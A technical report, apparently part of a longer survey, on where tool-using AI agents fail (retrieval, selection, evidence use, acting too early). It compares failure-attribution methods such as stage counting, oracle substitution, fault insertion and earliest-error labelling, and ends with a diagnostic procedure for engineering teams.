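A cause can take up a larger share of a model's failures simply because other failures have become rarer. Faulty synthesis accounts for 16.9 percent of Muse Spark's failures and 8.0 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's, which makes Muse Spark look worse at combining results. To get the share of all tasks that failed for this reason, multiply by the failure rate:

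rate = share of failures × (1 − pass rate)

Muse Spark makes this error in 3.0 percent of tasks (0.169 × 0.178), compared with 4.8 percent for Haiku (0.080 × 0.598). These are shares of all tasks, and Haiku fails many tasks before it has any results to combine, so the rates don't show how often each model succeeds once it reaches that step.

The same conversion changes the comparison between GPT-5.4 and its successor, GPT-5.5:

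| Main cause | GPT-5.4, share of failures | GPT-5.5, share of failures | GPT-5.4, share of all tasks | GPT-5.5, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 41.4% | 3.6% | 12.2% | 0.9% |
| Faulty synthesis | 11.2% | 19.8% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Task misunderstanding | 15.0% | 23.4% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| No tool used | 3.0% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Logical error | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
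| Wrong tool | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| All causes | 100% | 100% | 29.4% | 24.7% |

Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.4 stopped too early in about 122 and GPT-5.5 in about 9. That is 113 fewer, but total failures fell by only 47 because other causes increased. Bandi and colleagues suggest that newer models carry on to the end of a task and then make mistakes with the evidence they have collected. The increases in faulty synthesis and logical errors fit this explanation, and SING's results showed a similar shift when better search let more tasks reach the later stages. But the explanation doesn't cover failed tasks in which the model used no tool and so collected no evidence, which rose from about 9 with GPT-5.4 to about 32 with GPT-5.5.

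Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 have almost the same failure profile as GPT-5.5, although the three models come from different companies. Early stopping causes less than 4 percent of failures in each of them, and at least 11 percent in each of the other 17 models. The three also have the lowest shares of wrong-tool failures and the highest shares of faulty synthesis and logical errors. They may have improved in the same way, but the study does not rule out that the close match comes from a change in how the judging model labelled their runs.

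### Supplying only the right tools

Choosing among distractors does not seem to be the main difficulty for agents. *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested five agents on 427 MCP-Atlas tasks and found only modest gains when the agents were restricted to the gold tools.

The study sorts failures into six classes:

- **No-tool:** the agent does not call a tool.
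- **Routing:** it goes to the wrong tool.
- **Workflow:** it does not carry the task through its remaining steps.
- **Request or parameter:** it sends a poor query or wrong arguments.
- **Evidence use:** it mishandles what the tools returned.
- **Runtime:** the run itself breaks down.

When agents had only the gold tools available, many failures remained in the last four classes. In a close comparison of individual runs, agents used the same kinds of tools but got different results. The results depended on how precise the agents' queries were, whether they linked one piece of evidence to the next, and whether they kept going.

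According to figures from Bandi and colleagues, about 35 percent of runs across the 20 models failed, and a wrong tool was the main cause of 9.0 percent of those failures. Correcting every wrong-tool failure would raise the average pass rate by only about three percentage points, and GPT-5.5's pass rate by one point.

Giving agents the gold servers raised the pass rate far more in SING's tests on the same benchmark, where agents otherwise had to search a large library for their tools.

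The gold-tools study also tested two kinds of guidance, one pointing out missing evidence and the other suggesting a path through the tools. Guidance worked better before the agent gave its answer than as feedback afterwards. Even with guidance, many failures remained or moved to a later stage. The study concludes that access to the gold tools is necessary but not sufficient. The evidence that access is not sufficient is strong, but calling it necessary goes too far, since SING's agents sometimes passed with tools outside the gold set.

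*TheMCPCompany* (2025) examined 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 failed when it had to search for tools but solved when it was given the correct set. The model failed to find the tools, said so and stopped in only three of these tasks. In eight, it used the wrong tools and did not follow the instructions precisely. In 12, it used the correct tools but missed a detail of the instructions, such as the required output format.

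Replacing the search fixed all 24 failures, but this does not prove that the search caused all of them. The model ran each task again with the correct tools, and a second attempt can succeed by chance. The search may also have done indirect harm, for example by filling the context with irrelevant tools before the model turned to the instructions.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Agents need to check the facts before they take an action that changes something, such as issuing a refund. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues tested five models on this in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare.

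Suppose a customer reports a duplicate charge. Before refunding charge C2, the agent must find out its amount and establish that it is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Looking up another charge, C1, does not count even if it is for the same amount. A program checks the record of the run to see whether the agent had each required fact before it acted. This is stricter than checking the outcome, because an agent that refunds the right charge without looking it up still fails.

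In some cases, the model only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. In others, it had to investigate and then take exactly one action. The table shows results for each model running in its own company's agent program. The figures for acting before the evidence was complete cover only runs in which the agent tried to act. The last column covers only attempts made after the agent had all the required evidence.

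| Model | Correct judgements | Single-action cases completed | Acted before the evidence was complete | Succeeded once the evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

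The models nearly always judged a proposed action correctly and carried it out correctly once they had the facts. Most failures occurred because the agents acted before they had the facts. When the right outcome was to do nothing, they often stopped investigating too soon instead, as Claude Opus 5 did in 34.9 percent of those cases. The near-perfect results for agents that had collected all the evidence may somewhat overstate their ability, since those cases were probably easier.

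The gap between judging and doing also appears outside this benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that agents that succeed on separate parts of a task do not reliably succeed on the whole.

Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from 43 single-action cases. Three models still acted in about half of their completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record. When the researchers gave the agents the relevant tool responses directly, the agents had enough information to notice that the record was missing, but they still acted in 13 to 18 of the 43 cases, depending on the model.

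The agent program can change how a model fails without much changing how often it fails. When GLM-5.2 ran in its own program, it failed 66 percent of the single-action cases by acting too early and 1 percent by not acting. In a program that all five models shared, those figures were 29 and 37 percent, and its overall failure rate was almost the same.

### A figure that measures something else

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22.4 percent of failures came from using a tool incorrectly or choosing the wrong one. The benchmark has 621 questions that require information from several sources, and 77 tools for medicine, finance, maps, video and web search.

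This figure is probably not comparable to MCP-Atlas's 36.7 percent, because the analysis that uses these error types sorts the results of individual tool calls, not failed tasks. An agent can recover from a bad call, and it can fail a task without making one. In the same analysis, most calls returned nothing that helped answer the question.

The names of failures can also mislead. When GPT-5 had only web search, the most common cause of failure was a "retrieval miss", at 39.6 percent. Du, Zhang and colleagues define this as missing key information that was already in the tool or knowledge base, so it can be a failure to read or use a result just as well as a failed search, which is what the name would suggest in this report's terms. The next most common cause, at 28.2 percent, was drawing conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

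They also gave GPT-5 specialised tools, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 38.2 to 38.6 percent. It rose by 7.4 points on map questions and fell by 9.7 on medical ones. The researchers conclude that the obstacle is how agents use tools, not whether they have them. However, in the single-field tests, the specialised tools replaced web search, so some of the loss in medicine could come from losing a useful source.

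### Library size, model strength and the main cause of failure

These results may differ because most failures come from retrieval when the library is large, from selection when the model is small, and from the use of evidence when the model is strong and the tool list is short. The table compares the studies.

| Study | Tools available | Models | Stages tested | Largest source of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
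| SING | 7,471, through search | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Query to answer | Later stages; retrieval caused 91 of 299 failures with SING and 156 of 329 with MCP-Zero |
| *LiveMCPBench* | 527, through search | Models from 2025 | Query to answer | Search, 50.0% of errors |
| *TheMCPCompany* | A library, through search | GPT-4.1 | Query to answer, only for tasks solved with the right tools | Missed instructions despite correct tools, 12 of 24 |
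| SRA-Bench | 50 candidates from 26,262 skills | Eight models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.4 | Selection to answer | Often, not opening a skill |
| AgentFlux | 12 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Selection and arguments | Choosing the tool |
| Bandi and colleagues | 6 to 37 | 20 models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Muse Spark | Selection to answer | Early stopping, 18.7% of failures |
| *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* | Gold tools only | Five agents | Mostly application | Spread over several later steps |
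| Lin and colleagues | Supplied for each case | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three others | Gathering evidence and acting | Stopping or acting too early |

The first part of the explanation holds only when the search is poor. SING's experiments are the best test because they changed the library while keeping the tasks and the model the same. With MCP-Zero, retrieval caused 47 percent of failures in the full library and 31 percent in the smaller one. With SING's better search, the figures were 30 and 25 percent. A larger library causes more retrieval failures, but they made up less than half of all failures in all four conditions.

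How far selection explains small models' failures depends on what counts as selection. AgentFlux showed that one small model's main weakness was choosing the next tool, though the slightly larger Qwen-3-8B did far better on the same tasks. In MCP-Atlas, choosing a wrong tool caused at most 14.1 percent of any model's failures. If selection also includes deciding whether to use a tool at all, it accounts for 46.7 percent of o3 Pro's failures and 35.3 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's, but only 13.6 percent of those of GPT-5.4 Mini, which also scored poorly.

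Strong models have trouble with that decision too. GPT-5.4 left many useful skills unopened in SRA-Bench. In ToolFailBench, where the tasks were short, even the best model failed mainly by skipping the tool. As models get stronger, their ability to tell tools apart seems to improve more reliably than their tendency to use them.

The third part fits some strong models but not others. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed similar shares of MCP-Atlas tasks (79.1 and 78.2 percent), but the four causes related to handling results made up 46.6 percent of Opus's failures and only 14.4 percent of Gemini's. Gemini mostly stopped too early. In SafeActBench, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also failed mainly by not gathering enough evidence. In *LiveMCP-101* (2025), the most common failure was the semantic error, in which an agent's arguments are well formed but do not fit the task.

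Strong models with short tool lists usually seem to pick suitable tools. When they fail, it is typically because they collect too little evidence or misuse what they have. Which problem is more common varies with the model, the task and the agent program.

The table cannot settle the question because each study can find failures only at the stages it tests. MCP-Atlas attributes no failures to library search because it doesn't include that step. Sorathiya and colleagues traced most errors to the first search, but they scored only the ranking of tools, so they could not have found errors in using a tool. To separate the effects of model strength and library size, a study would need to run weak and strong models on the same tasks, with both short lists and large libraries, and diagnose every failure in the same way. Shi and colleagues varied the library but analysed failures for one model, while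 Bandi and colleagues compared 20 models without varying the library.

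## How to find the stage that failed

An error at one stage of a run may not become visible until a later stage. The mistaken creatinine clearance of 0.75 mL/min, for example, could come from the documentation, the agent's reading of it or the call. Developers can trace such a failure by counting how many tasks pass each stage, replacing a stage's output with the correct one, inserting a fault at a known stage, or labelling the earliest error in the record of the run.

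### Counting the tasks that survive each stage

To calculate conditional success rates, a developer must log every query, the ranked results, the documents the agent opened, each call with its arguments, each tool response and the final answer. The developer also needs a gold label for each stage. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks, with these invented results:

| Stage | Tasks that survive | Conditional success rate |
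|---|---|---|
| Query formation | 90 | 90% |
| Retrieval | 60 | 67% |
| Selection | 40 | 67% |
| Reading | 36 | 90% |
| Application | 30 | 83% |

Retrieval and selection have the lowest rates, so they are the obvious stages to check first. But each rate covers only the tasks that reached that stage, which are probably easier than the rest. The agent read the documentation correctly in 36 of 40 tasks, but it might do much worse on the 60 in which it never selected the right tool.

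The log also doesn't record what the agent understood, so a developer can't tell from it whether the agent misread the documentation or failed to apply it. To test this, the developer can give the model the same documentation and ask which unit the creatinine field takes. If the model answers correctly but still enters the wrong unit in its call, it more likely failed to apply what it read. The test is imperfect because a direct question draws attention to a detail the model may have overlooked during the task.

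### Replacing a stage's output

Oracle substitution measures how many failed tasks would succeed if one stage were fixed. The developer needs a log detailed enough to restart a run just before that stage, and a correct output to replace the one the stage produced. Some failed tasks will succeed on a second attempt by chance, so the developer should also re-run the failed tasks with nothing replaced.

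Suppose the developer runs three tests on the same 100 tasks. In the first, the developer supplies search results that always include the right tool, so the agent no longer depends on the ten bad queries. In the second, the search is unchanged, but the agent always selects the right tool if it is on the list. The third test combines both changes.

| Output replaced | Search failures | Selection failures | Reading and application failures | Successes |
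|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Search results | 0 | 44 | 16 | 40 |
| Selection | 40 | 0 | 16 | 44 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 31 | 69 |

Correcting the search results alone fixes 10 tasks and correcting the selection alone fixes 14, but correcting both fixes 39. The remaining 15 of those 39 tasks need both repairs because the search missed the right tool, and the agent would have chosen the wrong one even if the right tool had been on its list. These tasks would still fail if a developer tested only one repair at a time.

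Even if the rescued tasks were no harder than the others, the separate gains would sum to less than the joint gain. The chain formula would then predict 50 successes with perfect search, 45 with perfect selection and 75 with both, which are gains of 20, 15 and 45 over the baseline of 30. The joint gain is larger because each repair increases the number of tasks that can benefit from the other. AgentFlux's substitutions also had a joint gain, 72.5 points, well above the sum of the two separate gains.

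The gains from fixing each stage separately can also add up to more than the gain from fixing both together. If an agent picks the wrong tool because the list contains a confusing alternative, either a cleaner list or a better selector could prevent the failure, so testing each fix separately would count that task twice.

The table also shows that fixing one stage exposes errors in later stages. With correct search results, selection failures rise from 20 to 44. The agent is no worse at selecting tools, but it now reaches the selection stage in 24 more tasks where it chooses the wrong one. When search and selection are both correct, reading and application failures rise from 10 to 31 and account for all the remaining failures.

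Researchers had trouble identifying the stage that failed long before language-model agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) studied a system that captioned images by detecting objects, generating sentences and ranking them. The study had crowdworkers correct one component's output, then fed the corrections back into the system. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses one of the system's captions, "A blender sitting on top of a cake", for which no single component was clearly to blame. The detector had found a blender where there was none, though with low confidence. The generator had written an implausible sentence, and the ranker chose it even though it stood only 108th among 500 candidates.

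*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied the memory that an AI assistant keeps of earlier conversations. The assistant writes records, updates them, retrieves some of them and answers from what it retrieves. By replacing each stage's output in turn, the researchers traced 394 of 467 wrong answers to the stage that caused them. Retrieval caused 34 percent of those 394, writing 18 percent and updating 10 percent, which leaves 38 percent for the answer stage.

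A substitution can mislead if it changes more than one thing. Restricting an agent to the gold tools, as in the gold-tools study on MCP-Atlas, removes the need to choose but also shortens the prompt, which could help the agent read it. The result is an upper limit on real performance, because no real search system or selector is always right.

### Inserting a fault at a known stage

Substitution starts with a failure and looks for its source, whereas fault insertion introduces a known fault and follows its effects. The log must record the exact fault, where and when it occurred, and how long it lasted. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers, inserts faults in a repeatable random sequence, and logs each one.

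Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, applied this method to single tool calls. Their August 2026 benchmark has five checkpoints:

1. The model selects the right tool.
2. It understands the tool's name, description and schema.
3. It enters the right arguments.
4. It handles the tool's output or error message correctly.
5. It completes the task.

The benchmark has no library search, so it cannot detect a retrieval failure. Seven models used 16 simulated tools under normal conditions and with four kinds of disturbance at light, medium and heavy levels.

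| What the researchers disturbed | Examples | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.9% |
| Tool interface | Obscure names, vague descriptions, similar tools | 91.8% |
| User's request | Indirect wording, missing details, conflicts | 77.3% |
| Running of the tool | Unavailable services, unstable results, unclear status messages | 68.8% |
| Tool output | Missing, corrupted or competing evidence | 45.5% |

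Disturbed output hurt every model most, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 56.8 percent of those cases. The hardest cases were those with evidence removed from the output, where models succeeded 14.2 percent of the time on average. Some of these cases may have been impossible to solve. A person who checked 60 of them could recover at least part of the answer in all the light cases but in only 35 percent of the heavy ones.

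To find the earliest failed stage, a program checks each run in a fixed order: whether the model made a call, whether the format was valid, whether the tool existed and was the right one, whether the required arguments were present and correct, and whether the call or the final decision succeeded. The first failed check gives the visible error. The program then compares this error with those that the inserted fault could cause, directly or indirectly. If the error is an indirect effect, the program attributes it to the earliest stage that could have produced it. For example, when a disguised tool name leads a model to pick the wrong tool and fill in that tool's arguments, the program attributes the error to selection, not to the arguments.

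Applying this rule doesn't require a model judge, but it does require knowing which fault the researchers inserted, so a developer cannot use it unchanged on an ordinary failure. This reliance on the inserted fault also makes the attributed causes partly a product of the study's design. That includes the finding that wrong tool choices made up about 89 percent of failures after the interface was disturbed.

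Zheng and colleagues checked the labels on 98 failures by asking whether correcting the blamed stage would have saved the task. It would have saved 71 tasks, made up of all 48 with one failed check and 23 of the 28 in which one error led to others. It would have saved none of the 22 with several independent errors. The result for the first group was nearly guaranteed, since nothing else was wrong. The last group is more informative, because no single label could have led to a successful repair.

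They also tried two repairs on GPT-5.4 mini, each on 30 tasks. Many failures after a disturbed request looked like argument errors but began with the choice of a wrong tool. Instructions to reason more carefully about arguments left the score at 21 of 30. After a disturbed interface, adding a clear alias beside each obscure tool name raised the score from 21 to 30. The alias largely undoes the inserted fault, so this result is better evidence for the diagnosis than for aliases as a remedy.

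Two faults together were usually worse than either alone. Across five pairs of medium-strength faults, models succeeded in 44.8 percent of cases, compared with 62.1 percent when only the more harmful fault in each pair was present. A few combinations were easier than expected, possibly because an explicit error message made the problem more obvious. Tests of single faults therefore do not predict how an agent will handle several at once.

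### Whether a diagnoser can find the inserted fault

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested diagnosis in longer runs. Their agent answers questions that need several searches, each of which can depend on what the previous one found. The researchers replaced the results of one search, for example with irrelevant documents or a false claim, and let the agent continue freely. If the final answer was wrong, several diagnosers tried to identify the altered search.

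The table gives the share of correct diagnoses for Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions that need three searches. The coverage rule identifies the failed search as the earliest one whose results contain too little of the correct answer. The repair test repairs one search at a time, leaves the later ones unchanged, and identifies the failed search as the first one whose repair leads to the right answer.

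| Diagnoser | Fault in search 1 (43 failures) | Fault in search 2 (36 failures) | Fault in search 3 (21 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair test | 51% | 25% | 48% |

The coverage rule blamed the first search in 96 percent of all failures, so its 91 percent in the first column does not show that it can diagnose them. A method that always blamed the first search would score 100 percent in that column. A team that tested only early faults would therefore choose the worst method in the table.

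The repair test can fail because later searches still carry the original error. If a false name in the first search led the agent to look up the wrong person in the second, correcting only the first search may not change the answer. A variant avoids this by letting the agent redo all the later searches. However, it tests the first search first, and redoing everything after it can also remove a fault in the second search. In a separate experiment, where the researchers changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant document, the variant found 92 percent of faults in the first search and 14 percent of those in the second, compared with 88 and 59 percent for the original test. The variant probably attributed many errors to the first search that began later.

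These results cover only the faults that led to a wrong answer. The agent recovered from more than 80 percent of the inserted faults in these runs, so the failures are a small and possibly unusual group. Every diagnoser in the table except the language model that read the run used a mechanical procedure, and all three had access to the correct answer, which a developer often lacks.

A fault-insertion study also needs a control, because any change to a run can alter its outcome. Jiang, Liao and colleagues compared each planted error with a harmless change. Planting a wrong value in a memory record made 45 percent of answers wrong, compared with 2 percent for an edit that only reordered sentences. Moving distracting records to the top of the search results made 8 percent wrong, but so did moving unrelated records there, so the errors could not be attributed to the distracting content.

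*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) inserts a fault by changing one tool response and uses replay to keep the rest of the run constant. The program first records every tool response in a normal run. When it repeats the run with the fault, it replays the recorded responses for matching calls and uses the live tools once the agent departs from the original path. After the developer changes the agent, the program inserts the same fault again. For a Llama agent, adding retries raised success on some tool errors from 30 to 100 percent, but success with outdated data stayed at three or four cases in ten. A retry cannot help when the tool returns a plausible answer and no error. AgentCheck inserts only one fault at a time, so it would miss the interactions that Zheng and colleagues found.

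Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step without comparing it with any other. It found the faulty step in every run of one agent system and 95 percent of the runs of another, apparently by detecting traces that the insertion left in the wording. On a benchmark with both kinds of error, a similar classifier had the same overall score as GPT-4.1, but it located 65.7 percent of inserted errors and only 20.0 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1 percent of inserted errors and 54.5 percent of natural ones. The two kinds of error came partly from different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but a diagnoser that does well on inserted errors could still do badly on natural ones.

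### Labelling the earliest error

The fourth method requires the full trajectory, including the documentation as it stood at the time. A person or a model reads it and marks the first step that went wrong. Clear rules make the labels more consistent. In *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a trained model diagnoses failed searches for information by asking a series of questions:

1. Is the answer right but in the wrong format? If so, the error lies in the final answer.
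2. If not, did the agent have enough evidence to answer? If it did, the error lies in its reasoning.
3. If it lacked evidence, was its query sound? If so, the search system failed. If not, the query or the reasoning behind it was at fault.

When a run contains several errors, the earliest one determines the label. The system then keeps everything before that error and repairs the rest. With a ReAct agent running on Qwen3-8B, this fixed 21.8 percent of failed runs, while starting again fixed 12.2 percent. The same questions suit tool use if the tool's documentation replaces the evidence.

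The first visible mistake may not be what caused the failure, however. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting coding agents from different points in their own failed runs. They estimated

V(t) = P(success | everything up to step t, with the remaining budget)

If V falls sharply at a step, the agent lost its chance of success there. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it.

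The researchers measured 47 failed runs this way, with an average of 331 restarts each, and asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66 percent of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where it fell most. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the four, also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human reader reported a mistake in only one of those ten. But when the researchers tested 10 steps that the human had marked, the chance of success did not fall at 5 of them.

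The count of 7 in 188 makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are. In simulations, even the full measurement identified the exact step only 28 percent of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so there was often no single step to find. Naming the right stage is also easier than naming the exact step, since a label can be several steps off and still fall within the stage. But restarting failed runs at a judge's label lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points, while restarting at the measured point raised it from 44 to 57 percent.

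*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows for several steps contributing to a failure instead of one. Its small model learns the usual pattern of 100 successful MCP-Atlas runs and flags the steps in a failed run that depart from it. The model outperformed prompted language models, including GPT-5, at finding the erroneous steps. An unusual step is not always harmful, so a developer would still need to test whether correcting it helps.

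### Models as diagnosers

Jiang, Liao and colleagues first tried diagnosis in one pass. They told a model that its answer was wrong, gave it the whole record and asked which stage had failed. Across 215 failures, the model picked the answer stage in 74 percent of its first diagnoses. The repairs recovered 32 percent of failures, excluding yes/no questions, while answering again with step-by-step analysis recovered 31 percent, so the diagnosis added almost nothing. An early version of stage-by-stage diagnosis recovered 60 percent.

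The model may have attributed failures to the answer stage because a false record looks like good evidence. After the researchers planted a wrong value in memory, 97 percent of the resulting wrong answers cited the altered record. A diagnosis that assumes the record is correct will conclude that the agent misused the right information. Checking each stage separately requires the model to look for the missing fact elsewhere. It probably also takes more model calls, which could explain part of the improvement.

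The order in which a model checks the stages can bias which one it blames. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate legal rules into formal logic, back into English and into logic again. If the two logical versions differed, the instructions told a model to check the translation steps in order and name the first one that had changed the meaning. GPT-5.2 blamed the first step for 84 percent of the traffic rules that failed and 96 percent of the wildlife rules. Without the instruction to check in order, those figures fell to 9 and 16 percent.

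The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. GPT-5.2 now attributed the failure to the last step for 74 percent of the traffic rules, so it may have replaced one bias with another. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed GPT-5.2's translations with the original instructions, it attributed the failure to the first step in just under half of cases. GPT-5.2 still made the repairs, but it made better ones with Claude's diagnoses, and the number of traffic rules with matching logical versions rose from 124 to 136 out of 150. A person who checked 11 of Claude's diagnoses of its own translations agreed with 7.

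MemDoctor's success with separate checks is consistent with this result. GPT-5.2 considered all three steps in a single reply, so it could stop as soon as it found something to criticise. Checking each stage separately prevents this, especially if the model must point to evidence. The final version of MemDoctor accepts a diagnosis only if the model can locate the fact it cites in memory.

Neither study involved choosing or calling tools, so their percentages do not apply to tool use. The tendency to favour one stage probably does, since it appeared with different models and tasks, and Pothuru and colleagues' language model also tended to pick late searches in some tests. The breakdowns of MCP-Atlas failures could have a similar bias, because they depend on a model that picks one main cause for each run. Large differences between causes may be real, but small ones could come from the judging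 model.

Part of the diagnosis is also easier for tool use than it was in these studies, because a program can check whether the right tool was on the list, whether the agent opened its documentation and whether the call matched the schema. A model judge is needed mainly for questions such as whether the agent misunderstood a condition or drew the wrong conclusion from a result.

### A procedure for a team's own agent

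1. Log the queries, ranked results, opened documents, calls, raw tool responses and answers, along with the versions of the model and the documentation. Save enough of each run's state to restart it.
2. Re-run the failed tasks several times without changes. Their success rate is the baseline for every later repair.
3. Use a program to find the first failed check in each run, and count the survivors. Inspect runs that succeeded despite a failed check, because the gold label may be too narrow.
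4. Supply correct search results, then correct selections, then both. Use the same tasks and number of attempts each time.
5. If tasks still fail with the right tool, question the model about the tool's units, defaults and required inputs. Then supply correct arguments to see whether it can use the result.
6. Read a sample of the remaining failures, and allow more than one cause for each. Before letting a model label the rest, compare its labels with those of people, give it some successful runs, and change the order in which it considers the stages.
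7. Repair the stage or pair of stages with the largest measured gain for its cost. Test the repair on tasks that used to succeed as well as those that failed. MemDoctor's repairs fixed 94 wrong answers on one benchmark but broke 44 correct ones.
8. Insert faults that are rare in the logs but costly, such as outdated data or a wrong unit, and compare each with a harmless change at the same point.
9. Count the survivors again before choosing the next repair, since the weakest stage may have changed.
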